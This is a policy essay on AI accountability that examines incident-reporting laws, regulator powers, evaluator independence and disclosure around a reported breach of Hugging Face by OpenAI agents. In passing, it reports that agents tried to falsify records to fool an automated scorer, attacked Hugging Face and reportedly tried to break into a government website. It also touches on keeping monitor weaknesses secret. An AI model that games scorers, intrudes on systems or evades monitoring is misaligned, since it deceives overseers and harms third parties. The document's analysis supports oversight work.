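No law in force clearly requires a developer to prove to the public that it has fixed a fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify", with outside checks on companies' safety claims and a system for reporting harmful incidents. California's SB 53, passed later that year, includes incident reporting but no general requirement for outside audits.

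Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident the law defines involve actual harm, such as injury from a loss of control over a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

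The Hugging Face breach could plausibly fit only the fourth. The agents tried to falsify their records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts. The public may learn little even about a reportable incident, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and the annual summaries that the office must produce from 2027 will be anonymised. The law requires a developer to describe what happened, but not to prove that it has fixed the cause.

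Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. If checking OpenAI's remedies had to wait for such an audit, the first check would come about 17 months after the breach at the earliest. By then, the company will probably have replaced the models and much of the infrastructure.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the only arrangement discussed here in which the developer doesn't decide who gets access. However, the powers concern models on the European market, and an unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission must also protect trade secrets,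 so officials could confirm that a developer had fixed a problem without the public learning much about the fix.

### Who pays the evaluators

Auditors who depend on the company they audit have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but it directly pays Accenture, one of its evaluators. The two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but a favourable finding from it will persuade fewer people than the same finding from METR.

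METR took no payment for investigating the breach, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also needs the companies' permission to investigate. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this dependence. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Paying evaluators from a common fund would solve the problem of fees, but evaluators would still need developers' permission unless a regulator could send them in.

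### Secret findings

OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a short summary. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full description of how to switch off a monitor would help attackers, and companies fear that evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. During the exercise, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

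Security concerns justify delaying the publication of a weakness more than they justify never publishing it. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. It told Brotli's developers, who released fixed versions and published a record of the flaw. Evaluators could treat weaknesses in a monitoring system the same way, publishing how serious each one was and when it was fixed, but not how to exploit it.

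Readers also need to know when a company has removed something important, and the three recent arrangements differ on this:

| Outside work | What the developer could remove | What evaluators could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the breach at OpenAI | Any information not already public | Whether they thought anything important was missing |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
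| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | A few categories, such as customer data and model architecture | What kind of material was missing and whether they agreed with its removal |

For the first, METR and Redwood stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The second has no such statement, so a reader can't tell whether the summary omits a serious flaw. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

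### Does candour pay?

A developer might reasonably fear that a full account of its failures will bring more criticism than silence would. When OpenAI published its technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signs the company had missed, which OpenAI itself had disclosed. Fortune ran a headline about what OpenAI had left out.

Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret by staying silent. In another case, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried to break into a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this detail. A developer should therefore compare the criticism it gets for disclosing a failure with the criticism it would get if someone else found out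 first.

Developers also get some credit for openness. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a range of outside testers. The evidence for that grade predates the breach, so it doesn't show how the reviewers would judge a company that had disclosed a serious failure. In a smaller example, Mowshowitz responded to the November agreements by crediting OpenAI for what it had done while still listing what was missing.

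These cases are too few to establish how disclosure affects outside judgement, and a critical headline doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed. A researcher could test this by giving graders three versions of the same account of a failure, one describing only the failure, one adding the company's promises, and one adding an outsider's confirmation of the repairs. If graders scored the third version no higher than the second, developers would have little reason to let outsiders check their repairs.
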